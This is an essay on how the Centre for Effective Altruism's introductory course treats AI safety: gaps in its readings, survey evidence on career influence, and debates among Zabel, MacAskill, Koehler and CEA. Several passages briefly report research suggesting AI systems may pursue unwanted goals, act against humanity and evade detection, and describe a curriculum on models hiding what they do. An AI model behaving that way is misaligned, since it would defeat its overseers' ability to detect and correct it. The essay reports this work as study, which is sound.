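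For longtermism, by contrast, CEA's earlier syllabus included a criticism, Denise Melchin's "Why I am probably not a longtermist", among the core readings for week five. Commenting on the announcement by Dalton and colleagues, Melchin said she was "a bit appalled" that such a brief account of her personal disagreements was the best criticism EA could offer newcomers. Dalton largely agreed and had asked around for something better. CEA has seven critical pieces on AI to choose from, so a shortage of criticism can't explain why the core reading on AI includes none.

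The 80,000 Hours profile makes the gap more noticeable. Hilton presented the best arguments that the article was wrong, then replied to weaker objections, before advising readers on what to do. CEA sends participants straight to the advice, so many will read about careers in AI safety before reading any sustained criticism of the reasons for choosing one.

Week seven could make up for some of this. In the earlier syllabus, participants had to pick an idea that had surprised them but now seemed right, and look for the strongest case against it. Someone who picked AI would have good reason to open the optional list. But the required critique that week addressed EA in general, and a participant could choose animal welfare or longtermism instead. So for AI, the safeguard against going along with what the group seems to believe depends on participants choosing that topic or a facilitator raising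 the counterarguments.

### What a newcomer misses in 2026

The core list still gives newcomers a reasonable outline of the concern, evidence that prominent scientists share it, a sense of how much experts disagree about timing, and some ideas for getting involved. It is much weaker on what has happened since 2023.

One example is how quickly AI systems have improved. According to 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, the best models were barely better than random guessing on GPQA, a test of PhD-level science, in mid-2023. Since early 2025, many have outperformed human experts. Piper wrote long before this, and Roser's forecasts are also old. The World Economic Forum's republished version of his article, *Here's how experts see AI developing over the coming years* (2023), dates the Metaculus figure to November 2022, when forecasters gave even odds of artificial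 general intelligence by 2040. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a later and larger expert survey, but it isn't in the core reading.

Newer surveys might not lead newcomers to expect AI sooner. *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told?* argues against summarizing experts' views with a single median year. It suggests saying instead that surveyed experts see a 20% chance that full automation will be feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

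A more serious omission is evidence about how AI systems behave. In October 2025, Qureshi's *New 80,000 Hours problem profile on the risks of power-seeking AI* announced a replacement for the 2022 article that CEA still assigns, and called the old case "mostly theoretical". The replacement, 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, draws on recent evidence that AI systems might develop goals people wouldn't like, act against humanity to achieve them and avoid detection. It also says that the field has changed dramatically and that powerful systems now seem likely to arrive sooner. 80,000 Hours calls the evidence far from definitive, but a newcomer who finds Piper's argument too speculative would want to know about it.

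Even the description of the field is out of date. Hilton's summary, still on the Forum, estimates that about 300 people worldwide work directly on preventing an AI-related existential catastrophe. 80,000 Hours now estimates that a few thousand people work on the most important challenges from AI. The definitions differ, so the field has not necessarily grown tenfold, but the two numbers would give someone deciding whether to join it very different impressions. 80,000 Hours has also widened its concerns. Its *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* explains that its AI profile used to focus mainly on systems with goals at odds with human interests, and that more issues have become apparent as AI has advanced, including the risk that a small group could use AI to gain and keep unprecedented power.

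AI safety groups now teach much of this. MAIA's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), the summer curriculum of a student group at MIT, covers eight weeks of material, including evidence for misalignment, trends in what AI can do and technical approaches to safety. CEA can't fit that into one week of a general course, and doesn't need to. But it could replace 80,000 Hours' old profile with the new one without adding much reading, and it could require one of the seven criticisms.

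By April 2025 the syllabus was almost three years old, and organizers seem to have noticed. *We're revamping the Intro Fellowship!* (Jemima, 2025), an April Fools' post, said that many organizers thought it needed an update. Its joke list of problems to fix included "Too cause-neutral".

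## Whether the program steers newcomers toward AI too quickly or too slowly

The best evidence that EA outreach leads people into AI safety comes from two surveys by Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a major funder of the field. They asked people who worked on catastrophic or long-term risks, or seemed likely to, what had influenced their careers. Many credited EA groups, but the results on groups don't separate an introductory course from a group's talks, retreats and friendships.

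### What people in the field credit

Rose (2021), in *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020*, reported that respondents listed EA groups among their top few influences far more often than anything else the funder looked for. In a score that combined large and small influences, university groups earned 64% of the points that went to groups, or 76% when Rose gave some respondents more weight. Groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard alone earned 44%, or 53% with the weights. A fair number of respondents had founded or run the group they credited. Organizers spend far more time on EA than someone who attends eight discussions, so their answers are weak evidence about an ordinary participant.

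*The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (Bergal, 2026) gives results from the 2023 survey, in which 329 people named their top four influences without being shown a list. A quarter named a university group, 20% named 80,000 Hours and 12% named EA's conferences. Only six people named MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers, and five named the online AI Safety Fundamentals course. The survey mostly captured influences from 2020 to 2022, when MATS and the course were new. Bergal warns that the funder found respondents ad hoc, partly through organizations that do outreach, and that its name may have reminded people of programs it funded. "University group" can also mean an AI safety group, and two of the people whose career stories Bergal collected gave much of the credit to Harvard's.

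The 2024 EA Survey asked about CEA's online courses, though its respondents weren't limited to people in AI safety. Among highly engaged respondents, 9.4% said these courses had been important for getting involved, compared with 40.5% for an EA group and 62.1% for 80,000 Hours. Non-White respondents were about twice as likely as White respondents to select the courses (12% against 5.8%), so the courses may reach some people whom other routes miss.

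### Why the course's own effect is unknown

All these surveys rely on the recollections of people who got involved, so they leave out participants who dropped out or finished the course and went into unrelated work. Without those people, nobody can work out what share of participants moved into AI safety, let alone how many would have done so anyway. People who sign up for eight weeks of discussion about doing good are already unusual, and those who already find the AI argument plausible are probably more likely to stay.

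Careers also have several causes. Catherine Brewer, now a grantmaker in AI governance, found 80,000 Hours before university, joined Oxford's EA group, argued about AI with friends there and then did two summer fellowships. In one of the stories Bergal collected, Brewer guessed that coming to take AI safety seriously would have needed perhaps six more months without those people around. In a survey, this would count as a success for the group. It could be one, but a six-month speedup is a much smaller effect than causing a whole career.

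No published study seems to isolate the effect of the introductory course. *Cost-effectiveness of The Introductory EA Program and 80,000 Hours' 1-on-1 program* tries to estimate the course's value. For that estimate, a CEA employee suggested the 2022 EA Survey as a guide to outcomes. CEA's *Make your high-impact career pivot* reports a rating for a different course, a four-day career bootcamp. Participants give it an average of 8.9 out of 10 when asked how likely they are to recommend it. The rating measures how much they liked the bootcamp when it ended and doesn't track what they did next.

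A better test would be fairly easy to design. When a fellowship has far more applicants than places, as Yale's did in summer 2020, organizers could choose at random among the suitable applicants. Two years later, they could contact everyone in the draw and compare those who got a place with those who didn't. Each group's sample would be small, but several groups could pool their data.

### The complaint that groups push people toward AI

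Hawking argued in *Bad Omens in Current Community Building* (2022) that student groups were driving away people EA needed. One of Hawking's friends raised objections in the first session of an introductory fellowship. The organizers thanked the friend, gave no satisfying answer and spent the following weeks building on the disputed claims. Hawking also described an organizer who admitted they would "kind of want to" play a series of moves if it would turn a new undergraduate into an AI safety researcher.

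Hawking blamed the way groups measured success. Organizers were trying to produce "highly engaged" members, who are easy to count. That count misses a skeptic who takes two years to be persuaded and a civil servant who finds EA useful but never joins. Hawking feared that groups would gradually fill with people who accept arguments quickly. But Hawking thought counting committed people made sense for AI safety, where one person who changes career may be worth more than a hundred who merely approve.

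The replies were mixed. An organizer who had worked in Cambridge since 2015 shared many of the concerns. At a fair for new students that year, people at a nearby table had overheard about ten groups of students calling EA a cult. Another commenter didn't want to change much because of "a few 18 year olds" and pointed out that Hawking had invented the main illustration, in which a skeptical student leaves and an aimless one stays. One could as easily invent a skeptic who stays. This objection is fair, and Hawking admitted that people who leave rarely explain why. By 2023 the warning had reached EA's own conferences, where the talk *Potential pitfalls in university EA community building* cautioned organizers against being too zealous.

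A former president of Columbia's EA group gave a more detailed account that year. Within three months of joining EA through the Arete Fellowship, the student had flown to San Francisco for a conference and a retreat for longtermist organizers. Almost everyone at the retreat called AI safety the most important cause, and the student had no time to check their arguments. The student went home a longtermist who prioritized AI, and began to doubt this only months later.

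While president, the same student led a fellowship group of five. In the program's last week, the student asked the members which problem was most pressing. One said climate change, two said global health and two said AI safety, though neither had a background in AI. The student urged the two who chose AI safety to apply for conferences, workshops and advanced fellowships, and didn't follow up with the other three.

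The former president took the two votes for AI as a sign that something had probably gone wrong. This seems too strict, since someone with no training in economics who picks global health is also relying on other people's research. The unequal follow-up is more worrying. Even if the readings changed nobody's mind, a group that encourages only the people who choose AI will end up full of them, and those who came for global health may decide that EA has no place for them. The former president also suspected that facilitators matter less than this account implies, because the people who stay often held similar views already.

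CEA once gave organizers a financial reason to steer members toward AI. Besceli, who managed CEA's grants to local groups from 2018 to 2021, writes in *My disagreements with CEA's approach to stewarding EA* (2026) that CEA decided whether to renew a grant mainly by looking at cases in which a member had got a potentially high-impact job. Many organizers also gave members one-to-one career advice, so their funding could depend on what those members decided. Besceli now considers this way of judging grants a mistake but can't say how much it changed what organizers did. The criterion covered every cause that CEA thought important, not just AI.

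### Zabel's case for starting with the risk

Claire Zabel thought that outreach took too long to bring up existential risk. She led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking for longtermist community growth and, according to Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways*, managed the project behind the 2020 survey. In *EA and Longtermism*, a memo she wrote in July 2022 and published a year later, Zabel (2023) argued that people in EA whose priority was existential risk should talk more about that risk, and less about EA, when recruiting.

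Someone who believes a technology could soon kill everyone they love doesn't need a theory of impartial altruism to want to prevent that. EA involves caring about strangers and reasoning with numbers, and longtermism involves thinking about people who may live millions of years from now. Zabel worried that both put off capable people who would have worked on the problem for ordinary reasons. She doubted that anyone starting from scratch in 2022 would choose EA as the main route into this work.

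She also thought the direct approach was more honest. She felt it was "a bit dicey" to introduce people to EA while expecting them to end up somewhere more specific, and some newcomers were disappointed when a movement that had seemed to be about being a good person turned out to be about something else. Hawking and the Columbia student had similar concerns about hidden aims. A group that calls itself an AI safety group avoids at least that problem.

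Zabel's strongest counterargument was that she knew of relatively few people working full-time on risks from AI or pandemics who had come in through existential risk alone. But by her own account, most recruiters had led with EA for the previous decade, so it's not surprising that the alternative had produced few recruits. She wanted a medium-sized shift away from EA for a few years, but rejected the idea that nobody should recruit through EA.

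In the comments on the memo, OllieBase suggested that if EA had settled on a simple pitch for effective charities in the early 2010s and stopped teaching its principles, it might have taken much longer to notice existential risk. Jelle Donders added that someone who learns to look for the best way to help will work on existential risk for as long as it remains a priority, while someone recruited to work on existential risk may never ask what else matters. Barnes (2023), in *Tom Barnes's Quick takes*, similarly worried that organizations replacing longtermism with catastrophic risk in their public messages might bring in more resources but weaken the community's reasoning and long-term work that isn't about catastrophes.

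CEA's course only partly fits Zabel's advice. It now covers existential risk before longtermism, but it still doesn't reach AI until week six, after some participants have dropped out.

### The rise of AI safety groups

Students who want to start with AI can now join a group devoted to it. Bergal thinks that before 2023, many more of the people who went on to do useful AI safety work came through EA, and that people now more often encounter AI safety directly. Coefficient Giving funds both routes, including CEA and university groups. Bergal also recommends working for Kairos, which gives AI safety groups money and advice.

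MAIA's summer 2026 course at MIT takes the direct route into AI safety and is quite different from the Introductory EA Program. After a self-paced introduction to machine learning, participants spend a week on trends in AI and forecasts of when it might match human abilities. The next week covers how a developer can specify the wrong goal, and the one after that covers how a model can learn a goal its developers didn't intend, or hide what it is doing. Later weeks cover how AI could cause a catastrophe, how to supervise systems that people can't fully trust, and attempts to find out what is happening inside a model. The course ends with law and policy, followed by research and careers. Participants have no work outside the weekly meetings.

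Handbook readers get a single week on AI, which is enough to decide whether to learn more, but not to judge a research proposal or choose between technical work and policy. But the topics listed for MIT's course don't include whether AI matters more than malaria or factory farming. The course's name makes its subject clear, so nobody can fairly complain of being misled. People can still defer too much in an AI safety group, where everyone has already chosen the same cause.

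### MacAskill's alternative

William MacAskill thought that the move from EA groups to AI safety groups had probably gone too far. In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (October 2025), he wrote that EA should help society through the whole transition to advanced AI, including the welfare of AI systems, how they should behave, their use in persuasion and coups, and the governance of space. He rejected both the view that EA had served its purpose by finding AI safety and the view that it should go back to poverty and animals.

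MacAskill suggested that perhaps 30% or more of the content in EA's curricula should be on causes other than AI safety, biological risks, animal welfare and global health. He also wanted plenty of material on the values and habits of thought that people will need in a fast-changing world. He suggested that about half of public debate in EA could be about the transition to advanced AI. He was more cautious about jobs, suggesting that 15% of people might work mainly on causes outside those four for now, rising to 30% or more.

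The size of the change depends on what MacAskill's 30% is a share of. Thirty percent of the Handbook's 655 minutes of core reading is about 197 minutes, twice as much as the current week on AI. If the 30% applied only to the half or so that doesn't teach core principles, it would be about 98 minutes, or roughly one more week as long as the AI week. CEA could fit that into the current course, but the larger change would require a different one.

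MacAskill thought the case for the new causes was especially strong for students because of timing. If the typical group member is 20 and needs three years before contributing much to AI safety, someone who joined in 2025 would start contributing in 2028. That leaves only a few years of useful work if advanced AI arrives when MacAskill expects, and almost none if it arrives sooner. A student who joins at the end of 2026 would start in late 2029.

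Three years is a plausible average, but individual cases vary a lot. In Bergal's account, Adam Kaufman joined a reading group at Harvard and was working at the AI safety organization Redwood Research before finishing college. Marius Hobbhahn, who founded Apollo Research, received a book about AI risk in 2015 and began safety research in 2022. Bergal picked these stories as examples of success, so they show only that some people are much faster than others.

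Students who take up the causes MacAskill prefers, such as AI welfare, won't necessarily be ready any sooner. He admits that these areas have few organizations or fellowships to join, and he expects most people interested in them to do something else for now and switch later. His argument therefore depends on what will still be worth doing in 2028. He expects questions about power and AI rights to matter even after it is too late to influence whether AI systems share human goals. He also thinks an AI takeover is less likely if progress is slow, which would make other problems relatively more important. But slow progress would also give students more years to work on AI safety. MacAskill said the argument was not yet "totally slam-dunk" and expected it to get stronger over the next couple of years.

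A group could draw the opposite conclusion and try to train AI safety researchers faster. Similarly, the best counterargument MacAskill had heard was that AI safety was booming on campuses and that a university with only an EA group would miss out. He therefore made his view depend on the local group. Where possible, he wanted universities to have both an EA group and an AI safety group, with shared events, and the AI safety groups to cover more of his new causes. He thought Zabel's advice to emphasize EA less might have been right at the time, but that people had since taken it too far.

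Nick Laing, a frequent commenter on the Forum, liked the idea but warned against moving people to new causes too quickly, because they might give up hard-won skills and progress. MacAskill replied that the next two decades would probably bring more change than the last two centuries, so today's priorities were unlikely to remain correct.

### Does AI safety still need EA's ideas?

Arden Koehler, who runs the web program at 80,000 Hours, made a related case in a memo for the annual meeting of EA leaders that prompted MacAskill's post. 80,000 Hours now focuses on helping AI go well, but Koehler wanted it to keep teaching EA's ideas and sending people to the EA community. Nobody has a reliable method for making advanced AI go well, so people in the field must keep reconsidering their plans. They will face new moral questions, such as whether AI systems deserve rights, while being tempted by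 money and status to follow whatever is fashionable. Koehler thought EA better suited to this than the alternatives, including the wider AI safety community, which is becoming more professional and less inclined to go back to first principles.

Koehler's impression was that people who enter the field through EA do a fair amount of independent thinking. The former Columbia president had seen almost every highly engaged member settle on AI with little sign of having compared causes. Both based their views on people they knew. One reader of Koehler's memo suspected that teaching the concepts achieves little by itself, and that EA mostly finds and connects people who already think this way. If so, both sides of the argument about speed overestimate how much the syllabus matters relative to whom the course attracts.

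Another commenter called EA's work on AI safety a talent program for the AI company Anthropic. Someone who had worked in the field replied that EAs were far more common on the least glamorous safety projects than on the safety teams of AI companies.

### CEA's answer

CEA says it takes a principles-first approach, teaching EA's principles and leaving people to choose a cause. In *Rekindling the Fire*, a talk on principles-first groups, CEA's head of groups, McCurdy, describes them as places for discussion and for acting on one's values. McCurdy also cites surveys in which university groups did better than other kinds of outreach. MacAskill agrees with the approach but fears that in practice it can become cover for the "same old cause-areas we always had".

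Besceli, who returned to CEA in 2025 and left in March 2026, objected instead that much EA outreach guides people toward answers organizers have already chosen, and that growth makes this worse because people who already agree are the easiest to recruit. Growth is central to CEA's strategy for 2025 and 2026, alongside more varied funding and a better public image. CEA justifies it partly by the good that people do when they apply EA's principles to their careers and donations, and partly as a sign of recovery from the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been a leading EA donor. Besceli argued that anyone who mainly wants more people in AI safety should say so and recruit for that directly. This is close to Zabel's conclusion, but Besceli was concerned about open inquiry rather than the lost recruits that worried Zabel.

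CEA's growth lead replied that EA's openness matters but that "a question that never gets acted on doesn't help anyone". CEA tries to measure whether people act, knowing that any measure can distort behavior. The growth lead also asked critics for evidence of where CEA was harming the community. CEA can collect that evidence much more easily than its critics can. It could ask participants in weeks one and eight which cause they would choose and what would change their minds, then contact everyone a year later, including those who dropped out.

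Another commenter, Tristan Katz, compared organizers to science teachers, who explain what their field has found while encouraging students to question it. When someone asked whether EA's answers deserved as much confidence as cell biology, Katz suggested economics as a closer match. Others thought the arguments about AI deserved less confidence than economics.

By June 2026, eight months after MacAskill's post, CEA's chapter on AI still had only one core reading devoted to a cause he wanted to add, the 2017 talk on s-risks. Other groups had begun to teach the remaining causes. ENAIS's *Applications Open* (2026) advertised a free online fellowship for that autumn, with five weeks of discussion on subjects such as AI character and the concentration of power, then four weeks on a project. The fellowship was for people who already knew EA or AI safety, so a newcomer would need to take an introductory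 course first.
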